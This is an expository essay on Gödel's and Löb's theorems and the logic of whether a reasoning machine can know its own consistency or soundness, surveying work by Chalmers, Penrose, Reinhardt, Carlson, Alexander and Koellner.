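# Can an AI system know that it is consistent or reliable?

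## What do consistency, soundness and reliability mean, and what did Gödel and Löb prove?

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that a consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A computer program that derives conclusions from fixed assumptions by fixed rules implements a formal system, so the theorem raises the question of whether a machine reasoner can know that its conclusions never contradict one another, that they are all true, or at least that most of them are right. Logicians agree about the theorem, but its implications for minds and machines are much less settled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls its applications to the philosophy of mind controversial. Much of the disagreement depends on what "consistent", "right" and "know" mean.

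### Formal systems and the standards for judging them

A formal system F consists of axioms and rules of inference such that a program can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof in F is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last sentence of a proof is called a theorem. A program can therefore list every theorem of F by going through all finite sequences of sentences and outputting the last sentence of each one that is a proof.

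The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe the successor of a number, addition and multiplication, and include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it. Robinson arithmetic (Q) has no induction and is much weaker. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is far stronger than PA and is enough for all ordinary mathematics.

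F is consistent if there is no sentence A such that F proves both A and not-A. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence whatever, so an inconsistent system proves everything. F is sound if everything it proves is true, which for arithmetic means true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sound system is consistent, because A and not-A cannot both be true, but a consistent system may be unsound. Take a consistent F and add the axiom "F is inconsistent". The new axiom is false, so the enlarged system is unsound, yet no contradiction follows from it. (The reason depends on Gödel's second theorem and comes below.)

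A reasoner that answers questions is reliable on a stated class of questions if it answers them correctly at a high rate, though not necessarily every time. Consider a program that takes a whole number n, computes 2ⁿ − 2, and outputs "prime" if n divides the result and "not prime" otherwise. Of the 999 numbers from 2 to 1,000, the program is wrong only on 341, 561 and 645, so 99.7 percent of its answers are right. But it is always wrong on the class that contains just those three numbers, so a reliability rate is meaningful only for a stated class.

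This program is reliable but not sound. It answers that 341 is prime, a mistake that lowers its success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. But if someone added its answers to PA as axioms, that mistake alone would make the system inconsistent, which is worse than unsound. PA proves that 341 is 11 × 31, and every sentence follows from the contradiction.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

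The sentences of PA are about numbers, not about PA, so to express "F is consistent" in arithmetic, Gödel assigned a number to every symbol, every string of symbols, and every sequence of strings. One simple scheme gives the symbol 0 the number 1 and the symbol = the number 2, and codes a string by using these numbers as exponents of successive primes. The formula 0 = 0 then gets the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. Any scheme works as long as a mechanical procedure can convert expressions to numbers and back.

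Under such a coding, "x is the code of a proof in F of the sentence with code y" is a relation between two numbers, and a machine can test whether any given pair satisfies it. A formula of arithmetic expresses this relation, and even Q correctly proves or disproves each particular case. "F proves A" then becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a proof of A in F, which logicians abbreviate as □A.

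The consistency of F can also be expressed in arithmetic. Let ⊥ be a sentence that F refutes, such as 0 = 1. Then Con(F) is the sentence ¬□⊥, which means that no number codes a proof of ⊥ in F. This makes Con(F) a Π1 sentence, a claim that every number passes some mechanical test. Here, a number passes if it does not code an F-proof of ⊥. A single failure would refute Con(F), but no finite run of successes can prove it, because infinitely many numbers remain untested. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form.

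Two facts follow from this form for any consistent F that contains Q. First, F proves every instance of Con(F), namely that 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, that 1 does not, and so on. F may still fail to prove the general statement. Second, consistency guarantees that every Π1 sentence F proves is true. A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample, which F can verify by calculation, so if F proved the sentence, it would also prove its negation. Consistency does not give this guarantee for sentences which assert that a number of some kind exists.

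### The derivability conditions

For Gödel's second theorem, □ has to behave inside F as provability should. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays set out a first list of requirements in 1939, and Martin Löb replaced it in 1955 with the three conditions now in general use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives for PA. With "F ⊢ A" for "F proves A", they are:

1. If F ⊢ A, then F ⊢ □A. Whenever F proves a sentence, F also proves that the sentence is provable.
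2. F ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). F proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B.
3. F ⊢ □A → □□A. F proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

Condition 1 holds because a proof of A has a code number, and F can check that number. Condition 2 holds because joining the two proofs end to end and adding B as a last line gives a proof of B. Condition 1 is a fact about F that a logician may establish by any means, but condition 3 requires F itself to prove the corresponding general claim. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, which is a set of lecture notes, estimates in its chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* that verifying condition 3 for PA takes about a dozen pages.

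### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

The proof of Gödel's first theorem uses a general method for constructing sentences that are equivalent to claims about their own code numbers. Applying this method to unprovability gives the Gödel sentence G(F), for which F ⊢ G(F) ↔ ¬□G(F). F proves only that G(F) and ¬□G(F) have the same truth value, so the common paraphrase of G(F) as "I am not provable" is loose.

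**First incompleteness theorem.** Let F be a formal system that contains Q. If F is consistent, F does not prove G(F). If F is also 1-consistent, meaning that it proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical test", F does not prove the negation of G(F) either.

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser constructed a different sentence for which plain consistency is enough on both sides.

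**Second incompleteness theorem.** Let F be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic for □ to satisfy the three derivability conditions. Then F does not prove Con(F).

Q is too weak for the standard proofs of the second theorem. Primitive recursive arithmetic, a system between Q and PA, is roughly the minimum, and PA and ZFC are both strong enough. A few systems are designed not to satisfy these hypotheses.

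The second theorem concerns only what can be derived within F. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, it leaves open whether a conclusive argument of another kind can show that F is consistent, and for many systems one can. In 1936, for example, Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by using induction along an ordering longer than that of the natural numbers, a principle that cannot be proved in PA.

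A proof of Con(F) inside F would not have been worth much anyway. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own consistency, so finding Con(F) among F's theorems would give no reason to believe it. Given Gödel's result, if F contains enough arithmetic, such a proof would be evidence that F is inconsistent. As *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains, the more serious consequence is a limit on what one system can prove about another. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong systems such as ZFC by elementary methods that nobody doubts. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove Con(ZFC), and so neither can the weaker PA. A system stronger than ZFC may prove Con(ZFC), but this will hardly reassure someone who already doubts ZFC.

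In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether F proves a sentence that is equivalent in F to its own provability, the counterpart of the Gödel sentence. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) showed that it does, and his argument gave a more general result, now called Löb's theorem.

**Löb's theorem.** Let F be a formal system, consistent or not, that meets the conditions of the second theorem. For every sentence A, if F ⊢ □A → A, then F ⊢ A.

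We don't need to assume here that F is consistent, because an inconsistent F proves every A. The sentence □A → A means that if F proves A, then A is true. It is the instance for A of the reflection principle, a scheme that expresses the soundness of F one sentence at a time. When F is sound, every instance is true, but Löb's theorem implies that F proves □A → A only when it also proves A. Suppose F does not prove Goldbach's conjecture. Then F also does not prove "if F proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true", even though that may look obvious to someone who accepts F.

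The second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is the false sentence ⊥:

1. If F ⊢ Con(F), that is, F ⊢ ¬□⊥, then by elementary logic F ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥.
2. By Löb's theorem F ⊢ ⊥, so F is inconsistent.

Arbital's *Löb's theorem* gives the same derivation using the explicit statement 0 = 1. So a consistent F cannot prove even the most modest instance of its own soundness, that it does not prove 0 = 1.

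### A consistent system that proves itself inconsistent

Suppose that F is consistent and meets the conditions of the second theorem, and let F* be F plus the axiom "F is inconsistent", written ¬Con(F). If F* were inconsistent, then F would prove that ¬Con(F) leads to a contradiction, and hence would prove Con(F), which the second theorem rules out. So F* is consistent, even though it proves the false statement that F is inconsistent.

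When a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics asked whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence, Solovay (2004) gave this example, with PA as F, in a message titled *PA is consistent*. He conceded that people who doubt PA's consistency may find the example unconvincing, and offered Q as a replacement for PA. The argument for Q can be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic, which logicians generally treat as the standard for elementary, finitary reasoning.

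F* also proves its own inconsistency. Every proof in F is a proof in F*, and F* can prove this, so from "F is inconsistent" it derives "F* is inconsistent". Koskensilta (2006) points out in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements* that the second theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own consistency, but doesn't prevent an unsound one from wrongly proving that it is inconsistent. Adding the true sentence Con(F*) to F* therefore produces a contradiction, but adding the false sentence ¬Con(F*) does not, as a blog post from Oxford University Press (2016) explains.

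F* can prove that a contradiction exists even though it contains none. Because F* is consistent, it has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)* (Pruss, 2025) describes the case of PA, where the model contains an element that, in the model, codes a proof of a contradiction. This element is a nonstandard number, which comes after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and no finite list of lines corresponds to it. F* correctly proves, for each ordinary number, that it does not code a proof of a contradiction in F, but F* also proves that some number does.

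For a machine, the error would have practical effects. A program that searches for a contradiction in F and halts only if it finds one will run forever, but F* proves that it halts. A machine that drew its conclusions from F* would never contradict itself, but it could wait forever for the program to halt.

### Three meanings of "the machine knows that it is consistent"

Suppose F is the formal system whose theorems are exactly the machine's conclusions. Saying that the machine knows F is consistent may mean that it proves Con(F), is certain of Con(F), or believes Con(F) to some degree and with justification.

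Only proof is the direct subject of the theorems. If F is consistent and meets the hypotheses, Con(F) is not among the machine's conclusions.

The theorems imply nothing about certainty without a premise that connects being certain of a sentence with proving it, for instance that the machine may use whatever it is certain of as an axiom. Gödel drew such a connection in a 1951 lecture that *The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes. He argued that a person who perceives "with mathematical certitude" that certain axioms and rules are correct also perceives that they are consistent. This person therefore has a mathematical insight that the axioms do not yield, and cannot claim that the axioms contain all of mathematics. Gödel's remark shows that warranted certainty about one's axioms extends beyond what they prove, not that such certainty is impossible. A machine that turns this certainty into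 a further axiom faces separate difficulties.

Justified belief to a degree is weaker than either. A reasoner might consider Con(F) very probable because the axioms have a clear intended meaning, or because long searches have found no contradiction, and might give up the belief if one appeared. Degrees of belief and evidence do not appear in Gödel's theorem or Löb's. Because Con(F) is a Π1 statement, a single contradiction would refute it, while each search that finds none is only one more passed test. Such searches are also far better evidence of consistency than of soundness. F* would pass all of them, so a reasoner that wants grounds for thinking its answers are true needs some check on the answers themselves, beyond the absence of contradictions among them.

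## What happens when a reasoner is certain that it is sound?

If a reasoner can do arithmetic and understands a little about its own beliefs, being certain that it is consistent makes it inconsistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, derived this contradiction from a short list of premises about how certainty behaves. The premises are needed because Gödel's theorem alone implies nothing about certainty.

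In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that no computer program could match human mathematical understanding. His argument concerns mathematicians' "unassailable" beliefs, which they hold as beyond doubt, and assumes that these include a belief in the soundness of their own methods. The philosopher David Chalmers, who reviewed the book, came to think that this assumption was the weak point. He credits the central idea of his derivation to Daryl McCullough, another reviewer of the book, and calls it an adaptation of Löb's result.

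### The derivation

Let ⊢ A mean that the reasoner can assert A with complete certainty, and let Bel(A) be the sentence, in the reasoner's own language, that it believes A. (Strictly, Bel applies to the code number of A, as □ did.) The reasoner accepts the logical consequences of what it asserts and can do at least as much arithmetic as PA. Chalmers then assumes the following:

1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ Bel(A). Whatever the reasoner asserts, it can also assert that it believes.
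2. ⊢ Bel(A) ∧ Bel(A → C) → Bel(C). The reasoner is certain that it puts its beliefs together.
3. ⊢ Bel(A) → Bel(Bel(A)). The reasoner is certain that if it believes something, it believes that it does.
4. ⊢ ¬Bel(⊥). The reasoner is certain that it does not believe a contradiction.

The first three are the derivability conditions with belief in place of provability. The fourth is the self-certainty. Chalmers describes it as knowing that one is sound, but it requires only certainty that one is consistent, which anyone certain of being sound will also have.

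The derivation continues from there:

5. ⊢ G ↔ ¬Bel(G). Gödel's construction gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". The construction works for any predicate of code numbers, so it works for Bel.
6. ⊢ Bel(G) → Bel(¬Bel(G)). By line 5 the reasoner asserts that G implies ¬Bel(G). By condition 1 it asserts that it believes this implication, and by condition 2 that if it believes G, it also believes ¬Bel(G).
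7. ⊢ Bel(G) → Bel(Bel(G)). This is condition 3 applied to G.
8. ⊢ Bel(G) → Bel(⊥). By lines 6 and 7, a reasoner that believed G would believe both Bel(G) and its negation. By condition 2 it would then believe ⊥.
9. ⊢ Bel(⊥) → Bel(G). A contradiction implies every sentence, including G.
10. ⊢ G ↔ ¬Bel(⊥). Lines 8 and 9 make Bel(G) equivalent to Bel(⊥), so we can replace one by the other in line 5.
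11. ⊢ Bel(G). Condition 4 and line 10 give ⊢ G, and condition 1 gives ⊢ Bel(G).
12. ⊢ Bel(⊥). This follows from lines 8 and 11. (The published text cites lines 12 and 9, which must be a slip.)

Line 12 contradicts condition 4, so the reasoner asserts both that it believes a contradiction and that it does not. A reasoner without condition 4 can accept every line up to line 10 without a problem, and it then knows that if its beliefs are consistent, G is true. The contradiction arises when the reasoner adds that its beliefs are consistent.

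The derivation does not require the reasoner to be a computer. For a formal system, logicians prove the first three conditions using the fact that a program can list the theorems. Chalmers assumes these conditions instead, so they may also hold for a person whose thinking no program could reproduce. A person who meets them and is certain of being consistent is inconsistent too.

*Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough, 1995) gives a mathematical example of the same generality. The example is ZFC with every true sentence of arithmetic added as an axiom. No program can list the axioms of this theory, but a formula of set theory defines which sentences the theory proves. Gödel's argument requires only such a formula, so the theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

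Penrose derives a contradiction from several assumptions, including that some formal system captures his reasoning, and he rejects that assumption. Chalmers derives a similar contradiction without it, which undermines Penrose's reason for rejecting it. Chalmers concludes that we should instead give up the assumption that we know we are sound. In his view, we may well be sound, but we cannot know it unassailably.

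### Two lights and an island

An experiment by McCullough makes the result easier to believe. It begins with a subject who has two buttons, marked "yes" and "no", and wants to answer every question truthfully. The experimenter asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" Either button gives a wrong answer, so a truthful subject pushes neither. The subject can still know that he won't push "no", even though he has no way of telling the experimenter, so this isn't much of a paradox.

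The experimenter then replaces the buttons with probes that read the subject's beliefs from his brain. A "yes" light flashes if he believes the answer to the question is yes, and a "no" light flashes if he believes it is no. The experimenter now asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If he believes it will, the "yes" light flashes instead and he is wrong. If he believes it won't, the "no" light flashes and he is wrong again. He can avoid error only by having no belief either way, in which case the correct answer is "no". He can no longer know this answer and keep it to himself, because believing it would make the "no" light flash.

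Suppose the subject is also certain that all his beliefs are true. He can go through the same cases and see that either belief would be false. Since he has no false beliefs, he infers that he will have neither, and therefore that the "no" light won't flash. But this is a belief that the answer is "no", so the light flashes. A bystander who reasons the same way about a subject who really is undecided will get the right answer, without needing to be more intelligent. As McCullough says, the subject cannot do any better by thinking harder.

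The logician Raymond Smullyan had already described reasoners in this predicament in a 1986 conference paper, *Logicians who reason about themselves*, and in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987). The book is set on an island where knights make only true statements and knaves only false ones. A native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." A reasoner who accepts the island's rules accepts that the native is a knight if and only if he, the reasoner, never believes it, so the native's remark plays the same role as G.

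Smullyan calls a reasoner "conceited" if he believes, of every proposition, that if he believes it then it is true. Suppose such a reasoner visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and a native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The reasoner argues that if the native were a knave, the remark would be false, so he would come to believe that the native is a knight. Since he thinks he is never wrong, he infers that the native would then be a knight, which is a contradiction, and concludes that the native is a knight. But this belief makes the native's remark false, so the native is a knave and the reasoner is wrong.

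A reasoner who believes only that he is consistent can also get into trouble. Suppose he is what Smullyan calls a "type 4" reasoner, who knows propositional logic and satisfies conditions 1 to 3. He argues, "If I ever believe that the native is a knight, I will believe what he said, namely that I don't believe he is a knight. I will also believe that I do believe it, so I will be inconsistent. But I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight. That is what he said, so he is a knight." The reasoner now believes that the native is a knight and is aware of believing it, but he has also concluded that he will never believe it, so his beliefs are inconsistent.

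The visitor to the island can stop believing the rules, as Smullyan recommends. Chalmers's reasoner doesn't have this way out, because PA proves line 5 and a reasoner that accepts PA cannot reject what it proves.

### Penrose's restriction to Π1 sentences

Penrose (1996) replied that Chalmers's conclusion is far too drastic, and that mathematicians do trust their methods of proof, since the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. He argued that a system can trust itself if it judges only a restricted class of statements. He chose the Π1 sentences, which he described equivalently as claims that a given computation never halts.

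Penrose's example is a system B that asserts a Π1 sentence if and only if the sentence is true. No computer program can do this, because it would have to determine, for every computation, whether it halts. B is an oracle, an imaginary device that simply has the right answers. It outputs only its verdicts on Π1 sentences, but in what Penrose calls its "internal musings" it may think about anything, including the fact that its verdicts are always right. Penrose sees nothing inconsistent in this. Applying Gödel's construction to B produces a sentence that is not Π1, so B never has to assert or deny it.

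This is correct for B. "B asserts a sentence" means that the sentence is a true Π1 sentence, which is a claim about all numbers. "B does not assert G" is the negation of such a claim. It is true if a counterexample exists, so it has the wrong form for B to consider.

But suppose we replace B with a computer program M that also outputs only Π1 sentences. M asserts a sentence if it outputs that sentence after finitely many steps. "M never asserts G" is therefore a Π1 sentence, because it means that for every n, M does not output G at step n. Penrose notes in his reply that the Gödel sentence of a formal system is also Π1.

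The claim that M is sound, which we can call R, is also Π1. If R were false, a mechanical search through M's outputs and the numbers would eventually find a sentence that M outputs and a counterexample to it. R implies G by elementary reasoning, because if M asserted G, then by R it would be true that M never asserts G. So if M asserts R and also asserts the Π1 sentences that follow from its assertions by elementary arithmetic, it asserts G. In that case G is false and M is unsound. Restricting M to Π1 sentences therefore does not block the argument. Allowing a wider class of sentences would not block it either, since that class would still include G and R. A class narrow enough to exclude them would also exclude Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that M is consistent.

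Penrose would not regard this as an objection. He limited the robot mathematicians in *Shadows of the Mind* to Π1 sentences for this purpose, and he takes the argument to show that no computational system can both trust its own verdicts on such sentences and follow Gödel's reasoning. Since he thinks mathematicians do both, he concludes that they are not computational systems.

I think B supports this conclusion less than it seems. B's trust in itself is a musing, not an output, so B is like the subject with the buttons, who knows something he cannot convey. If we count musings as beliefs, B can also consider the sentence "B does not believe this sentence", and Chalmers's derivation applies again as long as B satisfies the other conditions. Human mathematicians can think about such sentences too.

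B also provides no evidence that people resemble it. Unlike human mathematicians, B would settle Goldbach's conjecture immediately, and its verdicts are right because Penrose defined it that way. To get from B to mathematicians, he needs the separate premise that their certainty about their own methods is justified, and Chalmers and McCullough deny that premise. According to McCullough, Penrose's conviction that he is sound implies only that he can never be convinced that his reasoning is computable, not that it isn't computable.

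It is also unclear whether Penrose's argument still works under the restriction. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern finds that a restriction to arithmetical sentences, which include all the Π1 sentences, invalidates two steps of the argument, which relies on the non-arithmetical assumption "I am F".

### What else could we give up?

A contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Chalmers admits that one could try to reject something other than condition 4, so we should consider what we would have to give up under each alternative.

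One could deny that any formula expresses what the reasoner believes. This fails for a machine, because its program provides the formula. McCullough considers it a real option for people, but it commits them to the view that no mathematics can describe the mind. If science produced a mathematical theory of the brain, computable or not, we could use it to define the sentences that an idealized human would find unassailable, and Gödel's construction would apply. Penrose rejects that view because he wants the mind to be beyond computation but not beyond science.

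One could also keep self-referential sentences out of the reasoner's language, as standard logics of belief in effect do. The most common one, KD45, contains conditions 1 to 3 and the assumption that beliefs are consistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that KD45 becomes contradictory if the language includes sentences like G. Ahrenbach argues that people can reason about such sentences and that advanced artificial agents will be able to as well. Game theorists already use self-reference when they define a fact as common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. A reasoner that can do arithmetic will have G in its language anyway.

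Condition 2 is not true of actual people, who often believe two things without drawing the conclusion that follows from them. But dropping it makes little difference. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz replaces "I believe A" with "A follows in PA from things I believe", which satisfies the condition automatically. If a program can list a person's beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with PA, then they do not imply that no contradiction follows from them. Schwarz also sketches a proof for people whose beliefs no program can list, provided that whenever they believe something, they also believe that they believe it.

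A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that this result does not show that nobody can consistently believe their mathematical beliefs to be consistent. Such a belief is about a person, so it need not be a mathematical belief itself. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 can also believe, without contradiction, that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. Schwarz accepted the objection. So a reasoner could be certain that its mathematics is consistent if it kept this certainty separate from its mathematics. But then it could not use the certainty as a premise in a proof, and it would be certain of the consistency of only some of its beliefs.

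Ahrenbach gives up condition 3, so his agents can believe something without believing that they believe it. Line 7 then no longer follows, and the derivation fails. This may protect a reasoner that is certain of its consistency, but not one that is certain of its soundness. Suppose the reasoner asserts Bel(A) → A for every A. From Bel(G) → G and line 5 it concludes ¬Bel(G), and so G. By condition 1 it then asserts Bel(G), which contradicts ¬Bel(G). This argument does not use condition 2 or 3. It is a version of a theorem of John Myhill and Richard Montague, which Stern states for any predicate that satisfies condition 1 and Bel(A) → A. The theorem also applies to Ahrenbach's own logic, because his knowledge operator keeps both the principle that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, which are inconsistent with each other when self-reference is available.

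This leaves condition 1. Without it, the reasoner would assert some sentences with complete certainty but be unable to assert that it believes them, even when someone points them out. A machine that describes its beliefs using its own program must satisfy the condition, because the computation behind each assertion can be verified in arithmetic, just as F's proofs can be checked in F.

Compared with these, condition 4 is easy to give up. A reasoner that drops it doesn't have to think it is unsound, and may in fact be sound, so Penrose's warning that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound is not a reason to keep the condition. The reasoner can remain certain of every theorem it has proved. It can be certain that PA is consistent, then add that to its axioms and be certain that the stronger system is consistent too. McCullough describes a mathematician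 who continues in this way through longer and longer sequences of theories, and who gets into difficulty only when he tries to formalize all of his reasoning at once, including the step of trusting what he has formalized. The derivation also allows a reasoner to think it very probable, though not certain, that all of its beliefs are consistent.

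## Can a machine know both its own program and that the program is sound?

Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computation, guarantees that a programmer can rewrite any program to give it access to its own full source code. A person, by contrast, would have to study her brain to discover that some formal system F captured her reasoning, and Chalmers points out that this discovery would use perception, which goes beyond the resources of F. A machine doesn't need perception to obtain its own code, so nothing obvious prevents it from knowing exactly which formal system it is. It is less clear that it can also know that this system is sound.

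### Lucas, Benacerraf and Penrose's "I am F"

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can match the human mind, because we can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true and the machine cannot prove it. But we can see this only if we can see that the machine is consistent, which may be very hard. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This hypothesis is an unsolved problem that can be stated as a Π1 sentence, so the enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Someone who could judge the consistency of every formal system could therefore decide every Π1 sentence. No machine can do that, so if Lucas assumes that people can, he assumes what he wants to prove. In a 1967 reply to Lucas, Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that a person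 is a machine but cannot know which one.

Penrose's argument in *Shadows of the Mind* avoids the first difficulty, because it doesn't require anyone to examine F and see that it is consistent. Let "I am F" mean that F captures every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use. In Penrose's own summary, a mathematician who is shown F reasons roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
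2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". By supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now proved that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If I am F, then F can prove this conditional as well.
6. But F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′), which contradicts step 4. So I am not F.

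In Penrose's version of the argument, the mathematician never claims to know that he is F. Chalmers's version begins with the stronger assumption "I know that I am F". The mathematician then has "I am F" among his beliefs, so F′ describes what he can prove, and he contradicts Gödel's theorem when he sees that G(F′) is true. This shows only that he cannot know that he is F, and he might still be F. Penrose wants to exclude that possibility too, and says his version rules out our being any system F that we could know, whether or not we ever come to believe that we are F.

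Both versions require the mathematician to know that his own methods are sound, because otherwise he could not prove the conditional in step 5. Chalmers derives a contradiction from such certainty alone, which makes this premise suspect. But there are consistent theories in which a reasoner knows, for every sentence, that if he knows it then it is true. We can use them to find out what else the reasoner can know about himself.

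### Reinhardt's theorem

In papers published in 1985 and 1986, the logician William Reinhardt studied these questions in a theory called epistemic arithmetic (EA). Its language is that of arithmetic with an added symbol K, where K(A) means that the reasoner knows A. The axioms are those of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain K, and four principles about knowledge:

- K(A), if A is logically valid.
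- If K(A → B) and K(A), then K(B).
- K(A) → A. This is factivity, the principle that whatever the reasoner knows is true.
- K(A) → K(K(A)).

EA also contains K(A) for each of these axioms A, so the reasoner knows all of them, including factivity.

Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows. The machine counts as knowing A if A eventually appears on the list, and it is factive, or sound, if everything on the list is true.

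EA is consistent, even though the reasoner in it is certain of being sound. It avoids Chalmers's contradiction because K is an operator, like "not", that attaches to sentences and not to their code numbers, so Gödel's construction cannot produce a sentence that means "I do not know this sentence". If the reasoner is a machine, its program e provides an arithmetical formula, "e lists the sentence with code x", which is true of exactly the sentences that the machine knows. The sentence "e never lists this sentence" is therefore in the machine's language and is true, but the machine cannot tell that it is about the machine's own knowledge.

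Now suppose that the machine also knows its program. For every sentence A, it knows that K(A) holds if and only if e lists A. Reinhardt proved that this is inconsistent with knowledge of factivity, and Alexander gives a short proof:

1. By Gödel's construction there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ "e does not list D".
2. K(D) ↔ "e lists D", because e is the machine's program.
3. K(D) → D, by factivity.
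4. Suppose D is false. Then e lists D by line 1, so K(D) by line 2, so D is true by line 3. Hence D is true.
5. The machine knows lines 1 to 3 and can follow this reasoning, so it knows D. By line 2, e lists D, and by line 1, D is false.

The proof assumes very little about the machine. The machine has to know the axioms of PA and the rules of propositional logic, but the proof doesn't need the principle K(A) → K(K(A)). If line 3 were true but the machine did not know it, lines 1 to 4 would still show that D is true. The machine couldn't reach this conclusion, so D would be a truth that it never lists, and there would be no contradiction.

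Writers often summarize Reinhardt's theorem as "a machine cannot know its own code". Alexander points out that this summary omits a hypothesis. Reinhardt also assumes, without stating it separately, that the machine knows its own factivity, meaning it knows that whatever it knows is true.

### Knowing one without the other

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine can know that it is sound and also know that it is some program, without knowing which. Formally, for every formula A(x), the machine knows that some program lists exactly the numbers n for which it knows A(n). Timothy Carlson proved that this is consistent with EA in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). His proof depends on a detailed analysis of infinite ordinal numbers. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), the proof was so difficult because Carlson's machines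 know that they are truthful.

It is easier to construct a machine that knows exactly which program it is but not that the program is sound. Alexander (2013) does this in *A machine that knows its own code*. For each number n, he writes down a list of axioms containing PA, the principles of EA other than factivity, and the statement that the machine knows exactly what program n lists. He also adds K(A) for every axiom A. A program can list the consequences of these axioms, and we can compute that program from n. By the recursion theorem, there is some n for which the computed program lists the same sentences as program n. For this n, the axiom about what the machine knows is true.

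The machine is also sound, because all of its axioms are true. Alexander proves this from the outside, but by Reinhardt's theorem the machine cannot know it. (Aldini, Fano and Graziani return to Gödel and the idea of mind as machine in a 2015 paper, *Theory of Knowing Machines*.)

| What the machine knows about itself | What it gives up | Possible? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it is sound, and exactly which program it is | Nothing | No | Reinhardt |
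| That it is sound, and that it is some program | Knowing which program | Yes | Carlson |
| Exactly which program it is | Knowing that it is sound | Yes | Alexander |

Alexander's machine knows less about its own soundness than the table suggests. Since it knows its program, it can replace K with an arithmetical formula that meets the conditions of Löb's theorem. The machine therefore knows "if I know A, then A is true" only for sentences A that it already knows. In particular, it doesn't know that it will never list 0 = 1.

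Carlson's machine does know that it will never know that 0 = 1. But if we showed it the source code of its own program, e, without saying whose it was, the machine could not work out from the code that everything e lists is true. Another theorem of Reinhardt's, which Koellner reports, implies this. If a reasoner knows, for every sentence A, that A is true if F proves it, then the reasoner also knows some sentence that F does not prove. An example is the Gödel sentence G(F), which the reasoner can prove because it knows that G(F) is true if F proves it. But program e lists everything that Carlson's machine knows, so the machine knows no sentence that e does not list, and it cannot know that e is sound.

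"I know that my program is sound" can have two meanings. It can mean that the machine knows that whatever it knows is true, which is possible. It can also mean that the machine knows that everything listed by program e is true, where e is in fact its own program. This is impossible, whether or not the machine recognizes e as its own.

### Koellner's verdict on Penrose

Koellner uses these results to assess the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. He works in EAT, which adds a truth predicate to EA. EAT proves Gödel's 1951 claim that either no machine can match the idealized human mathematician or there are mathematical problems that this mathematician could never solve. It does not prove the first alternative, since Reinhardt showed that EAT is consistent with the mathematician being a machine. Carlson's theorem implies that EAT is consistent even with the mathematician knowing this.

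According to Koellner, EAT seems to cover everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assume, so their arguments cannot succeed without further assumptions. He thinks a subtle distinction may have misled them. EAT proves that there is no particular machine that the mathematician knows himself to be. It doesn't follow that he cannot know that he is a machine, let alone that he isn't one. Reinhardt's consistency proof shows that the assumptions of EAT allow Benacerraf's possibility, that the mathematician is a machine but doesn't know which one.

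The "I am F" argument needs more than EAT. In step 3 the mathematician says that F′ is sound, and therefore that its axiom "I am F" is true. To formalize this, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) uses notions of truth and provability that can apply to sentences which themselves mention truth and provability. Doing this consistently is hard, because an unrestricted notion of truth allows sentences such as "this sentence is not true". Koellner uses a system called DTK. He finds the argument unsound there, because in two of its steps Penrose applies rules for introducing "true" and "provable" to indeterminate sentences, which have no definite truth value.

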